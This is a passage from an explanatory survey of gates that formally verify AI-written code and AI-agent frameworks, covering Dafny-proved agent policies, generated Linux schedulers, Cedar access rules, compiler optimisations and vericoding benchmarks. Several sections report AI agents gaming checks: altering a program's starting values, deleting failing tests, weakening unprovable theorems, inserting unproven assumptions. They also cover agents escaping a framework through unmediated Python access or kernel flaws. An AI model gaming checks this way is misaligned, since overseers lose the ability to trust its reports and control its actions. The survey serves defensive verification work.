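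These assumptions imply that the operational model follows its policy at every step, whatever the AI does. For any run of the operational model, assumptions 2 and 3 ensure that the abstract model has a run with the same actions and with matching states and events throughout. Every step of that abstract run is safe by assumption 1, so every step of the original run is safe by assumption 4. Dafny has checked this proof.

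Other work treats unpredictable components in the same way. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) puts everything the system cannot predict, including the model's answers, random numbers, clock times and human decisions, into one arbitrary sequence. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the language model as an adversary, and describes this as the strongest position available to a method that doesn't look inside the model. A weaker guarantee about average behaviour would need assumptions about how the model selects words.

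The drawback of assuming the worst is that the proof cannot rely on the model's good judgment. If the framework allows the model to delete files in the workspace, the proof must cover the case where it deletes them all. The designers then have to accept that outcome or add a rule against it, such as a limit on deletions, even if the actual model would never delete every file.

### Effects outside the interface

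The theorem is about events in a model of the framework. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney need another assumption, *effect exclusivity*. Everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the `Action` interface and appear in the model as an event. If the agent can open a file in some other way, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that file.

This is a strong assumption for a framework that runs in Python, where any code can access files and the network. It might hold as long as people write all the code around the model and don't use that access. An agent that writes its own tools in Python could break it with a single line. A language that doesn't give code this access by default, or Scala with capture checking, would prevent this.

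Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, since it never depended on the model's behaviour. That is true of the theorem but less clearly true of effect exclusivity. A flaw that lets a program escape from the framework exists no matter which model is running, but a more capable model is more likely to find and use it. Moon and Varshney cite a real example of such a flaw, a Linux kernel fault called Copy Fail, which let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost ten years before its disclosure in April 2026. They recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, so that a failure of one doesn't remove all protection.

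A policy can also be weaker than intended. The published Dafny theorem treats a file as part of the workspace if its path starts with the workspace's path. For the workspace `/work`, the path `/work/../private/key` passes this test, but it leads out of the workspace because `..` means "go up one folder". The guarantee therefore also depends on whether the software resolves such paths before it compares them.

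### The PocketFlow result

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, an agentic framework of about 100 lines. PocketFlow runs an agent as a graph, in which each node does one piece of work and returns an action that determines the next node. The verified version has four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only in the workspace, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps.

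Writing specifications and proofs for a framework normally takes experts a long time. Moon and Varshney left most of this work to an automated process in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Dafny files, with safeguards against empty specifications. In four runs on two example agents, one that reads files and one that searches documents, Dafny accepted all the final proofs. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

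Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. These tests are the only direct evidence about the running program, because the proof doesn't cover the Python interpreter, the operating system, timing or code that runs in parallel. The software that turns the model's text into an `Action` is also part of the trusted base, but it doesn't have to interpret every request correctly. If it mistakes one requested file for another, the framework still applies the policy to the `Action` it receives.

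As far as Moon and Varshney know, this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. The framework is small, which limits what the result shows about larger ones. Production frameworks may have dozens of kinds of action, each adding cases to the proof, and Moon and Varshney leave testing the method at that scale to future work. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* predicts that developers will reserve formal proofs for a few powerful abilities, such as making payments, changing the structure of a database or starting other programs.

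### Rules that depend on uncertain facts

A policy might forbid an agent to email confidential documents, but a framework cannot always determine whether a document is confidential as it can determine whether a tool is on a list. Another model may have to estimate the likelihood that a document is confidential. A high threshold for blocking lets some confidential documents through, while a low one stops some harmless emails.

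*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the estimated error rates, without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose a secret leaks only if two filters both miss it, and each filter misses 10% of secrets. The chance of a leak is 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both filters miss the same secrets. The method would use 10% unless it had information about how the errors are related. The accuracy of its result still depends on the accuracy of the two error estimates.

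### Which changes need a new proof

An agent that modifies itself can change its model's weights, switch to a different model or reword a prompt without invalidating these proofs, because such changes affect only which answers the model gives, and the proofs already cover every answer. A gate could accept these changes without running Dafny again and the proved properties would still hold, although the agent might become less useful.

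Changes to the code around the neural network need a new proof. In SEVerA, these include a new agent program, contract or fallback. In a contained framework, they include changes to the code that carries out actions and every new kind of action. Dafny may well accept a new action that is far too powerful. If an agent adds an action that runs any shell command, and the policy allows it, Dafny can still prove that the framework follows the policy. But a shell command can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs, and the framework would record each of these as the same permitted event.

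## Where has AI-written code been put into use behind such a check?

Amazon's customers can run access rules that a language model wrote and an automated analysis checked. The developers of LLVM, a widely used compiler, have adopted 13 optimisations that a model proposed and a solver verified, although people wrote the code that went into the compiler. Google says it has included a circuit rewritten by an AI in a chip design. Most other cases are still experiments, including those in which a model writes code for the Linux kernel.

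### Linux schedulers

A scheduler decides which program each processor core runs next, and for how long. The default scheduler in Linux, EEVDF, has to suit every kind of machine. Since version 6.12, administrators can replace it with their own eBPF program through an interface called `sched_ext`. The kernel loads the program only if the eBPF verifier accepts it.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, have a language model write schedulers for particular workloads, such as a Redis database that shares a machine with other jobs. Their system first measures how the workload performs under EEVDF. The model, GPT-5.5 in most tests, then writes the new scheduler in stages:

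1. It describes the strategy in a structured format that doesn't depend on any programming language. One such description gives Redis high priority whenever it is ready to run, and requires background jobs to keep at least 85% of their usual throughput.
2. It defines the data that the two parts of the scheduler will share. MorphSched then freezes these definitions.
3. Two parallel requests to the model produce the two parts. One is an eBPF program in C, which makes the scheduling decisions inside the kernel. The other is a Rust program, which loads the first and collects statistics.

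MorphSched checks that both parts match the frozen definitions and compiles them. It then submits the eBPF part to the verifier, which checks for the usual memory errors and endless loops.

The checks don't show that every job gets to run. A scheduler that ran only Redis could still use memory correctly and make each decision in a few steps, so the verifier would accept it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model might write such a scheduler if its only goal is to make Redis faster.

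MorphSched therefore also measures the background jobs. If `B` is their throughput under EEVDF and `b` their throughput under the new scheduler, a target of 85% gives this shortfall:

`max(0, (0.85 * B - b) / B)`

If the background jobs normally complete 1,000 operations a second but only 600 under the new scheduler, the shortfall is 0.25, and MorphSched rejects the scheduler no matter how fast Redis has become. In one test, the slowest 1% of Redis requests took at least 14.1 milliseconds under EEVDF and at least 10.9 milliseconds under the generated scheduler, while the background jobs kept 89.2% of their throughput.

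The kernel adds a watchdog: if a job that is ready to run waits too long, `sched_ext` removes the scheduler and Linux returns to the default one. The watchdog protects all jobs, including those that MorphSched doesn't measure, but it acts only after a job has stalled, so a job that runs at a tenth of its normal speed may never trigger it. The measured target would catch such a slowdown, but only in the background jobs in the test.

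Zhang and colleagues tested 120 combinations of machine, main workload and background load. The main workload improved in all of them, by 26.5% on average. For three of the four workloads, improvement was measured on the slowest 1% of requests, and the average request became slower in 9 of their 90 combinations. MorphSched wrote each scheduler for one combination and tested it on that same combination, so the results don't show how a scheduler would perform if the workload changed.

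More drafts failed the performance measurements than the static checks. In 24 selected cases, the model needed 69 attempts, of which 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 missed their performance targets, and 24 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues ran the schedulers on a real Linux kernel, but only in benchmarks. They state that their checks are not a formal proof of correctness and that production use would need stronger analysis and longer tests.

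An earlier system, SchedCP, has a static check for starvation. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked the coding agent Claude Code to write a simple scheduler without special support. Only one of three attempts succeeded, and it took 33 minutes and cost $6. The agent also needed full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine.

With SchedCP, the agent submits its scheduler code to a gate. The eBPF verifier runs first, followed by an analysis that looks for starvation and unfairness. SchedCP then tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP issues a signed token for a limited trial run and restores the old scheduler if performance drops. The agent never needs administrator rights.

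SchedCP's agent made compiling the Linux kernel 1.79 times as fast by choosing and configuring schedulers that people had written. The agent's own code produced a smaller gain. For batches of 39 short jobs and one long one, it wrote a scheduler that starts the long job first, which reduced the average delay by 20%. Zheng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They measured speed and cost, but not how many unfair schedulers the additional analysis catches.

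### Access rules in Amazon's agent platform

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a commercial service for running AI agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool request and checks it against the customer's Cedar policies. AWS says the gateway blocks every request unless a policy allows it. AWS chose Cedar because the policies have to be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

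Customers can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English and have a model translate it. An example in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lets certain users make small refunds. In simplified form, it reads:

`permit(principal, action == "process_refund", resource) when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && context.input.amount < 200 };`

The service checks the translated rule in two ways before the customer activates it. It first compares the rule with the schema of the available tools, which would reveal, for instance, that the refund tool has no input called `amount`. According to AWS's documentation, automated reasoning then looks for policies that allow too much, allow too little or contain conditions that no request can satisfy, such as `amount < 200 && amount > 500`.

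The analysis can't show that the rule matches what the customer intended. If the customer had asked for refunds "up to 200", the rule above would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly 200. The analysis would miss this error because the rule would still be a reasonable policy that some requests satisfy. Someone has to read the rule or try it out to find the mistake. AWS recommends using logs to test a policy before enabling it in production.

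Amazon has since extended the feature beyond what Cedar alone can analyse. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can use results from Guardrails, a service that detects harmful content and sensitive information. Policy analysis can cover what happens after a detection, but not whether the detector is right.

Cedar rules also can't take earlier requests into account. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer policy language, Dogwood, that can express constraints on time and on the order of an agent's actions. A model can translate English into Dogwood too.

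### Verified policy code for a single agent

VeriGuard, which Miculicich and colleagues at Google presented in 2025, writes its policies in ordinary Python. A model first turns the user's safety requirements into a specification, asking for clarification if needed. It then writes the policy, a Python function that decides whether the agent may take a given action. VeriGuard tests this function and tries to prove with a program verifier that it satisfies the specification. If the proof fails, the model revises the function.

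All this happens before the agent starts work. While the agent is running, VeriGuard calls the function before every action and blocks any action the function rejects. For example, a function for hospital records might allow an agent to read a patient's diagnosis only if the person asking is a doctor. The proof would cover every combination of role and record, but the surrounding software would still have to correctly identify who is a doctor.

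In VeriGuard, the model helps write both the specification and the code, so if it misunderstands the user, it can prove that the function follows the wrong rule. In SEVerA, people write the specification for the whole agent. Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on benchmarks, not in a live service.

### Compiler optimisations

Compilers improve programs by applying thousands of small rewrites called *peephole optimisations*. The old code defines what the new code should do, so a gate doesn't need a separate specification for this kind of change. It only has to check that the two behave alike, which is called *equivalence checking*.

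Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, use a language model to look for rewrites that LLVM has missed. One of their examples takes an 8-bit number `x`, raises it to at least 1, doubles it and raises the result to at least 16:

`max(2 * max(x, 1), 16)`

The model proposed leaving out the first step:

`max(2 * x, 16)`

If `x` is 0, the old code compares 2 with 16 and the new code compares 0 with 16, so both return 16. If `x` is 1 or more, the first step has no effect. The two versions therefore always return the same result.

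Alive2, an SMT-based checker that LLVM's developers use, can establish this automatically by searching for an input on which the new code goes wrong. It doesn't require the two versions to be identical in every case, because some operations in LLVM have no defined result. In the example, the program promises that doubling `x` never exceeds the 8-bit range. If `x` is 200, the promise is broken and LLVM treats the result as *poison*, a value with no reliable meaning. Alive2 therefore checks a relation called *refinement*, which Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define as follows:

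- If the old code does something that LLVM leaves entirely undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns poison, the new code may return any value, but it must not do anything entirely undefined.
- In all other cases, the new code must return the same value as the old code.

LPO took more than 800,000 short sequences of instructions from real projects, including Linux and the programming language Python, and prompted models to improve them. LLVM's optimiser checked the syntax of each proposal. LPO then discarded proposals that were unlikely to help, for example because they needed more instructions, and passed the rest to Alive2. If Alive2 found a counterexample, the model received it and could try once more.

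Over eleven months, LPO found 62 potential optimisations, of which LLVM's developers confirmed 28 and adopted another 13. They turned each adopted example into a more general rule, wrote the C++ code for it and measured its effect on hundreds of real projects. One of these rules changed the compiled form of 2,476 files. None of the rules that Xu and colleagues tested made a standard set of benchmark programs significantly faster, which they attribute to LLVM's maturity.

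It is unclear how much the counterexamples helped. With one model, LPO found an average of 15.6 of 25 known optimisations when it returned errors to the model and 10.4 when it didn't, but these errors included syntax messages as well as counterexamples. A talk published by LLVM (2025) describes a similar tool, Iago, which also returned Alive2's counterexamples to a model, and reports that this method "Does not work, at all."

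### What an equivalence check leaves out

Alive2 analyses loops by *unrolling* them, which means writing out a fixed number of rounds one after the other. Suppose a program divides `x` by `b` through repeated subtraction:

`q = 0`

`while x >= b: x = x - b; q = q + 1`

An optimiser might replace a loop that divides by repeated subtraction with a single division. If Alive2 unrolls eight rounds of the loop, it never checks 50 divided by 5, which takes ten subtractions, so a rewrite that went wrong only after the eighth round would pass. Unrolling more rounds covers more inputs but soon makes the formula too large to solve. Alive2 also represents memory as a limited number of separate blocks, so its results for code that uses memory hold only within that limit.

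Liao and colleagues built Trivet to remove some of these bounds. A language model writes a proof in Lean that the rewrite is correct, and Lean checks it. For the division loop, a suitable invariant is that `q` plus the whole-number part of `x / b` never changes. At the start, `q` is 0, so the sum is the correct answer. Each round lowers `x / b` by 1 and raises `q` by 1, so the sum stays the same for any number of rounds. At the end, `x` is smaller than `b`, so the whole-number part of `x / b` is 0 and `q` is the answer.

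Trivet reached a verdict on 147 of 148 rewrites from LLVM's repository, about half of which were invalid. The rewrites included some that Alive2 couldn't solve in two hours. For one of these, Trivet took less than six minutes to prove that dividing a 32-bit number by another, rounding down and multiplying back never gives more than the original number. But on easy cases Alive2 took less than a second, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so a gate might use Trivet only when Alive2 fails. Trivet handles only simple loops and doesn't yet support memory or floating-point numbers.

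Even a perfect equivalence check covers only the two pieces of code it compares. LPO's rewrites are single examples, but a compiler needs a rule that recognises every similar case. *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM* (2016) describes Alive, a small domain-specific language in which LLVM's developers can state such a rule and the conditions under which it applies. A checker then verifies the rule for every suitable type of number up to a certain size.

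When an AI writes the rule directly in the compiler's C++ code, Alive2 can check only what the rule does to particular programs. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 19 real tasks of this kind and tested their patches on up to 1,000 small programs per task. Patches by GPT-5.4 mini produced at least one incorrect rewrite in 7 of the tasks. Patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by LLVM's developers produced none, which is good evidence that those patches are correct, but not a proof.

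The same experiment shows an advantage of equivalence checking over ordinary tests. One task involved adding eight copies of a single bit in one-bit arithmetic, which always gives 0. Some agents' patches replaced the whole calculation with 0. LLVM's test rejected them because it checked for a particular, longer sequence of instructions. The researchers suggested a corresponding change to LLVM, and its developers accepted it.

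Equivalence checking can also help train a model. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) uses Alive2's results as part of the reward for a small model that learns to optimise code. Such training makes correct rewrites more likely, but a gate would still have to check each one.

Some of these methods go back to LLMLift, which Bhatia and colleagues presented in 2024. It translates existing programs into DSLs, such as those for processing large data sets or for calculations on special hardware. The model first writes the translation in Python, which it writes more reliably than the DSL, along with any loop invariants the proof needs. A verifier then checks that the translation is equivalent to the original program. Bhatia and colleagues evaluated LLMLift, a research system, on benchmark programs.

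### GPU kernels and a circuit

Language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), using small programs called *kernels* for operations such as multiplying matrices. Faster kernels can save a company a lot of money, so developers increasingly ask language models to write them. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for such programs. They used it to verify kernels written by people, language models and compilers.

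A GPU divides its work among many groups of threads, and *LARK* (2026) objects that Volta's evaluation checked only the first pair of these groups. The result covers the whole kernel only if all groups behave alike. *LARK* also notes that Volta compares one kernel with another, so the reference kernel must itself be correct.

Rounding causes another problem. In standard double-precision arithmetic, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A checker that uses exact arithmetic treats the two as equal. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports AI-written kernels that pass both ordinary tests and checks of this kind but still behave incorrectly, so its proofs include floating-point arithmetic.

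AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well. One of its tasks was to improve an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips by editing its design in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Engineers had already optimised the circuit, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

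A circuit design can contain unnecessary bits. For example, an adder for two 4-bit numbers produces a sum of at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits into 5 bits. If the design reserves 6 bits, the sixth is always 0, and an engineer can remove it without changing any result.

Google DeepMind required the new circuit to pass functional verification, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. Its account doesn't name the verification methods, so it is unclear whether they proved the circuit correct for all inputs. Functional verification also doesn't show that the rewrite improves the finished chip. The software that turns Verilog into a physical layout had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve mainly made the saving earlier in the design process. Google said it had integrated the change into an upcoming TPU.

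### Do any of these systems modify themselves?

None of the changes described above is self-modification in the strict sense, because none alters the system that proposed it. MorphSched and SchedCP change the operating system that other programs run on. LPO and the coding agents work on a compiler, and LLMLift translates other people's programs.

VeriGuard and AgentCore come closer, because a model writes rules that an agent must follow. But the model writes them from a person's request, and the agent doesn't propose changes while it works. If Amazon let an agent submit new rules for its own gateway, that would be self-modification, and Amazon would need a gate like Antahkarana's, which treats changes that loosen the policy differently from those that tighten it.

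AlphaEvolve affects systems that later models depend on. Besides changing the circuit, it sped up a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models behind AlphaEvolve. These changes can make the next model cheaper to train or run, but they don't alter AlphaEvolve's own instructions. Google DeepMind's white paper describes a separate feature, meta prompt evolution, which is a form of self-modification because the model suggests instructions for AlphaEvolve's own prompts.

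The table compares the cases in which an AI proposed the code.

| Case | Who proposes the code | Language | What the static check establishes | Left to tests or people | What was measured | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphSched | GPT-5.5 and two other models | Intermediate description, then Rust and C for eBPF | Memory safety, bounded execution, valid kernel calls | Speed, fair treatment of other jobs | 26.5% average improvement in 120 combinations | Experiment on a real kernel |
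| SchedCP | Claude Code | eBPF | As above, plus a search for starvation and unfairness | Speed, behaviour in a trial run | 20% less delay with newly written code | Preliminary experiment |
| AgentCore policies | A model, at a customer's request | Cedar | The rule fits the tools and isn't contradictory or obviously too broad or narrow | Whether the rule matches the customer's intention | Commercial product, not an experiment | Production since March 2026 |
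| VeriGuard | A language model | Python | The policy function satisfies its specification | Whether the specification is right | Performance on agent-safety benchmarks | Experiment |
| LPO | Several language models | LLVM's intermediate code | The new code refines the old, within Alive2's bounds | General rule, C++ code, benefit | 62 found, 13 of them adopted | Search was an experiment; adopted rules are in LLVM |
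| Compiler patches | Four models in coding agents | C++ | Each tested rewrite is correct | Programs outside the test set | Incorrect rewrites in 0 to 7 of 19 tasks | Experiment |
| LLMLift | A language model | Python, then a DSL | The translation is equivalent to the original | Speed | Translation of benchmark programs | Experiment |
| Volta | People, models and compilers | GPU code | Two kernels are equivalent | Whether the reference kernel is correct | Verification of common AI operations | Experiment |
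| AlphaEvolve's circuit | Gemini models | Verilog | The circuit's function is unchanged, by methods Google didn't name | Benefit to the finished chip | Removal of unnecessary bits | Integrated into an upcoming TPU |

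## How often do AI systems pass the check, and when is a pass worthless?

VeriGuard and Trivet both need a language model whose output can pass a verifier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models do this on small programs. *Vericoding* means writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program satisfies it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (which adds contracts and proofs to Rust).

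One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so `[1, 1]` is 3 and `[0, 0, 1]` is 4. In simplified form, the contract reads:

`requires valid(a) && valid(b)`

`ensures valid(result) && value(result) == value(a) + value(b)`

Here `valid` means that a list contains only 0s and 1s, and `value` calculates the number that the list stands for. The model receives this contract without a description in English. It could write the addition taught in school, which starts at the lowest digit and carries a 1 where necessary. The proof then needs an invariant that holds after `i` digits:

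`value(digits written so far) + carry * 2^i == value(first i digits of a) + value(first i digits of b)`

For 3 + 1, the lowest digits are both 1, so the program writes 0 and carries 1. Both sides of the invariant are then 2.

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models five attempts on most tasks and ten on tasks with long numbers like this one. After each failure, the model received the checker's error messages.

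| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column is a fair measure for a gate. If the checker is sound, a developer can send the same task to nine models and use whichever answer passes, though this costs up to nine times as much.

Dafny's scores are highest partly because its whole numbers have no upper limit and its solver finds much of the proof. Verus works with Rust's number types, which have a limited range, so the model must also prove that no calculation exceeds that range. Verus is also newer, and models have seen less of it. In Lean, the author usually has to write out more of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics and have little practice with programs. A person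 writing Lean also sees what remains to be proved after every step, but the models got this information only between attempts.

The models usually wrote a program without difficulty but failed at the proof. Longer solutions failed more often. On the tasks with long numbers, at least one model succeeded in 48.4% of cases in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

The Lean tasks include two older collections, CLEVER and VERINA. At least one model solved 8.1% of the CLEVER tasks and 25.4% of the VERINA tasks. Both collections originally required the model to write the specification as well, but Bursuc and colleagues supplied it.

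These scores are a baseline from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. On DafnyBench, where the program already exists and the model only adds annotations, the best score had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. Newer tests are also more like ordinary software development. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing project. Agents with access to files and the internet may find a published solution, so their scores should be treated with some caution. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) warns that such leaks can invalidate a benchmark's overall result.

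### What larger projects require

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified core parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) is the company's own account of the result, and press reports largely repeat it.

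According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini models then wrote the proofs in Lean. Finally, agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

The proofs cover the compiled program for Arm processors, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. This made them very long. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine code. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement mentions only "over three million lines".

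Google says the work took four weeks and that expert teams have historically needed years for such a task. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google has not disclosed the cost. Earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster. The result is narrower than some headlines suggest. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of Signal's code library.

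In a project on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust that developers had written for production (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, 2026). A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean. Because Rust restricts how parts of a program can share memory, the proofs avoid most of the difficulties that pointers cause.

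The finished development has 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 for each line of Rust. Agents wrote proofs on their own, and Lean checked them. Ho and colleagues report that the verified Rust can meet SymCrypt's requirements for performance, portability, deployment and maintainability.

Claims about time saved are hard to check. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports that verifying the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which checks how programs use references to data, took 27 working days with AI. It estimates that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, but nobody did it that way for comparison. In the New York Times, Cade Metz describes start-ups such as &Truth that are building AI systems meant to verify software in hours or days, but gives no results showing that the systems can do this.

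### When the code or the prover changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, so every change requires a new check. Signal already does this for a recent addition to its protocol, which protects messages against future quantum computers. Signal's staff wrote in a technical blog post, quoted in iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*, that they rerun formal verification whenever a developer submits a change. If the check fails, someone has to repair the code or the proof.

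A proof can also fail when the program hasn't changed. A new version of Lean might rename a theorem that the proof uses or change how an automatic proof step works. In languages such as Dafny, small changes can affect the SMT solver's search. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) notes that a solver's response can change even when an edit doesn't change a formula's meaning. For example, renaming a variable might make a two-second proof time out.

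In all these cases, the gate would reject a program that is as safe as before. Keeping the old prover alongside the old proofs can postpone the problem. When an upgrade becomes necessary, an AI can try to repair the proofs, and the new prover will reject any repair that doesn't work.

The best evidence that agents can do this at scale comes from a related task. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one prover, Rocq, to another, Lean, in six weeks. This was a bigger change than moving to a new version of the same prover. The original took six years, according to Tom's Hardware, but the agents had finished proofs to follow.

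### Specifications that exclude nothing

A proof can be flawless and still worthless if every program satisfies the specification. Consider again the retry rule, which turns a 32-bit number `h` into a delay `d`. Any of these three lines could spoil its contract:

`ensures d < 0 || d >= 0`

`ensures d <= 2147483647`

`requires h > 0 && h < 0`

The condition `d < 0 || d >= 0` is true for every number, so a delay of −8 satisfies it.

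Any program that returns a signed 32-bit integer satisfies the condition `d <= 2147483647`, because 2,147,483,647 is the largest such integer.

No `h` satisfies the precondition `h > 0 && h < 0`, so even a good postcondition is useless. With `ensures 0 <= d <= 59`, for example, the verifier has to show that every permitted `h` leads to a delay in this range. Since no `h` is permitted, there is nothing to show, and a rule that always returns −8 passes. Dafny would report the problem if other verified code called the rule, but ordinary Python code could call the translated rule without this check.

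A specification can also exclude some wrong programs but let others pass. If the contract for binary addition required only `valid(result)`, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains no digit other than 0 or 1.

Bursuc and colleagues looked for such cases by reading five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. So in roughly a quarter of this sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's authors intended. The researchers don't count this as cheating, because the models had solved the tasks they were given.

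Weak specifications can also make a model look better than it is. Bursuc and colleagues reported results for another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because the specifications for those tasks allow more trivial solutions. Of these tasks, 41.8% were solved by at least one model, compared with 26.8% of the other Lean tasks.

### Models that change the task

Sometimes the specification is sound but the model changes what it has to prove, as the Dafny agents did when they altered a program's starting values. According to Banerjee and colleagues, earlier checks that compared the programs as text missed these changes, so the agents' reported accuracy was too high. They also cite program-repair agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs. Similarly, an agent that can edit a Lean file may weaken a theorem it cannot prove. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*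 (2026) classes this as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

Bursuc and colleagues use software to search each answer for known ways of cheating, such as commands that switch off the proof check or a postcondition replaced by `true`. They found no cheating that the software had missed in the solutions they read by hand. This is reassuring for the benchmark, but this kind of filter can only find patterns that its designers have thought of.

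A gate can instead use its own copy of the specification to check the AI's code and proof, so that any changes the AI makes to the specification have no effect. The runtime in Li and colleagues' Lean experiment did much the same with theorems. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* also freezes the theorem, and a separate program confirms that the finished file uses only approved axioms.

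This is harder when the AI has to add annotations throughout an existing program, because it must be able to edit the file. SEVerA's solution, which produced no violations in its tests, is to compare the structure of the two programs. In outline, the comparison has three steps:

1. Parse the original and the edited program into trees that represent their instructions.
2. Leave out the annotations that the AI may add, such as invariants and assertions.
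3. Accept the edited program only if the remaining trees are identical.

A changed starting value would appear as a difference between the trees, but an extra space or comment would not. The permitted annotations must be ones that Dafny has to prove, because Dafny has a statement that makes the verifier assume a fact without proof. An AI that could add this statement could make almost any program pass.

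### Testing the specification itself

Freezing a specification doesn't help if it was empty from the start. A *vacuity test* can detect an impossible precondition by using a solver to search for an input that satisfies it. For `h > 0 && h < 0`, the solver finds none, and the gate rejects the specification.

A *discrimination test* checks whether the specification can distinguish good programs from bad ones. Its designers run the verifier on programs known to be wrong. For the retry rule, these might include the faulty first draft and a rule that always returns 75. If the verifier accepts either, the specification is too weak.

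The rule `delay = 0` is a harder case. It satisfies the original specification but is useless. The designers could exclude it by requiring `d == abs(h rem 60)`, but this would repeat the correct program's code and rule out other good solutions.

Copying code into a specification is also dangerous because the code may be wrong. Suppose an AI can see the faulty first draft when it writes the specification. It might write `ensures d == abs(h) rem 60`. The draft satisfies this condition by definition, even when it returns −8.

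When generating their Dafny files, Moon and Varshney guard against such specifications with an *information barrier*. The step that derives the safety properties has no access to the material that would let it restate the code. Further checks reject specifications that are vacuous or don't discriminate. Dafny accepted the final proofs, but it would also have accepted proofs of an empty specification, so its acceptance isn't evidence that these safeguards work. A barrier also doesn't help if the same model misreads the user's request when it writes both the specification and the code, as can happen in VeriGuard.

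Soni runs a discrimination test on the Antahkarana system's checker. For each of the three properties the checker should establish, Soni built a model that violates it. After 4 steps the checker found an action without a valid token, after 5 a token used twice, and after 8 an agent that kept acting once the supervisor had stopped it. These tests run with every change to the software, so they would immediately reveal a fault that made the checker accept everything. But they cover only three violations, all of which Soni chose.

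According to ETV Bharat, Google DeepMind's researchers tested the system by restoring two bugs that Signal had already fixed to a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This shows that the specifications exclude at least these two bugs. A failed attempt to prove the altered version secure would have been weaker evidence, because the agents might just not have found the proof.

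Soni also writes the acceptance tests for each new ability before the ability itself. When the AI proposes a change to its policy, it must predict how the change will affect a collection of past cases. If the prediction is wrong, the system closes the proposal. This filters out changes that the AI doesn't understand, but a harmful change could still pass if the AI predicts its effect correctly.

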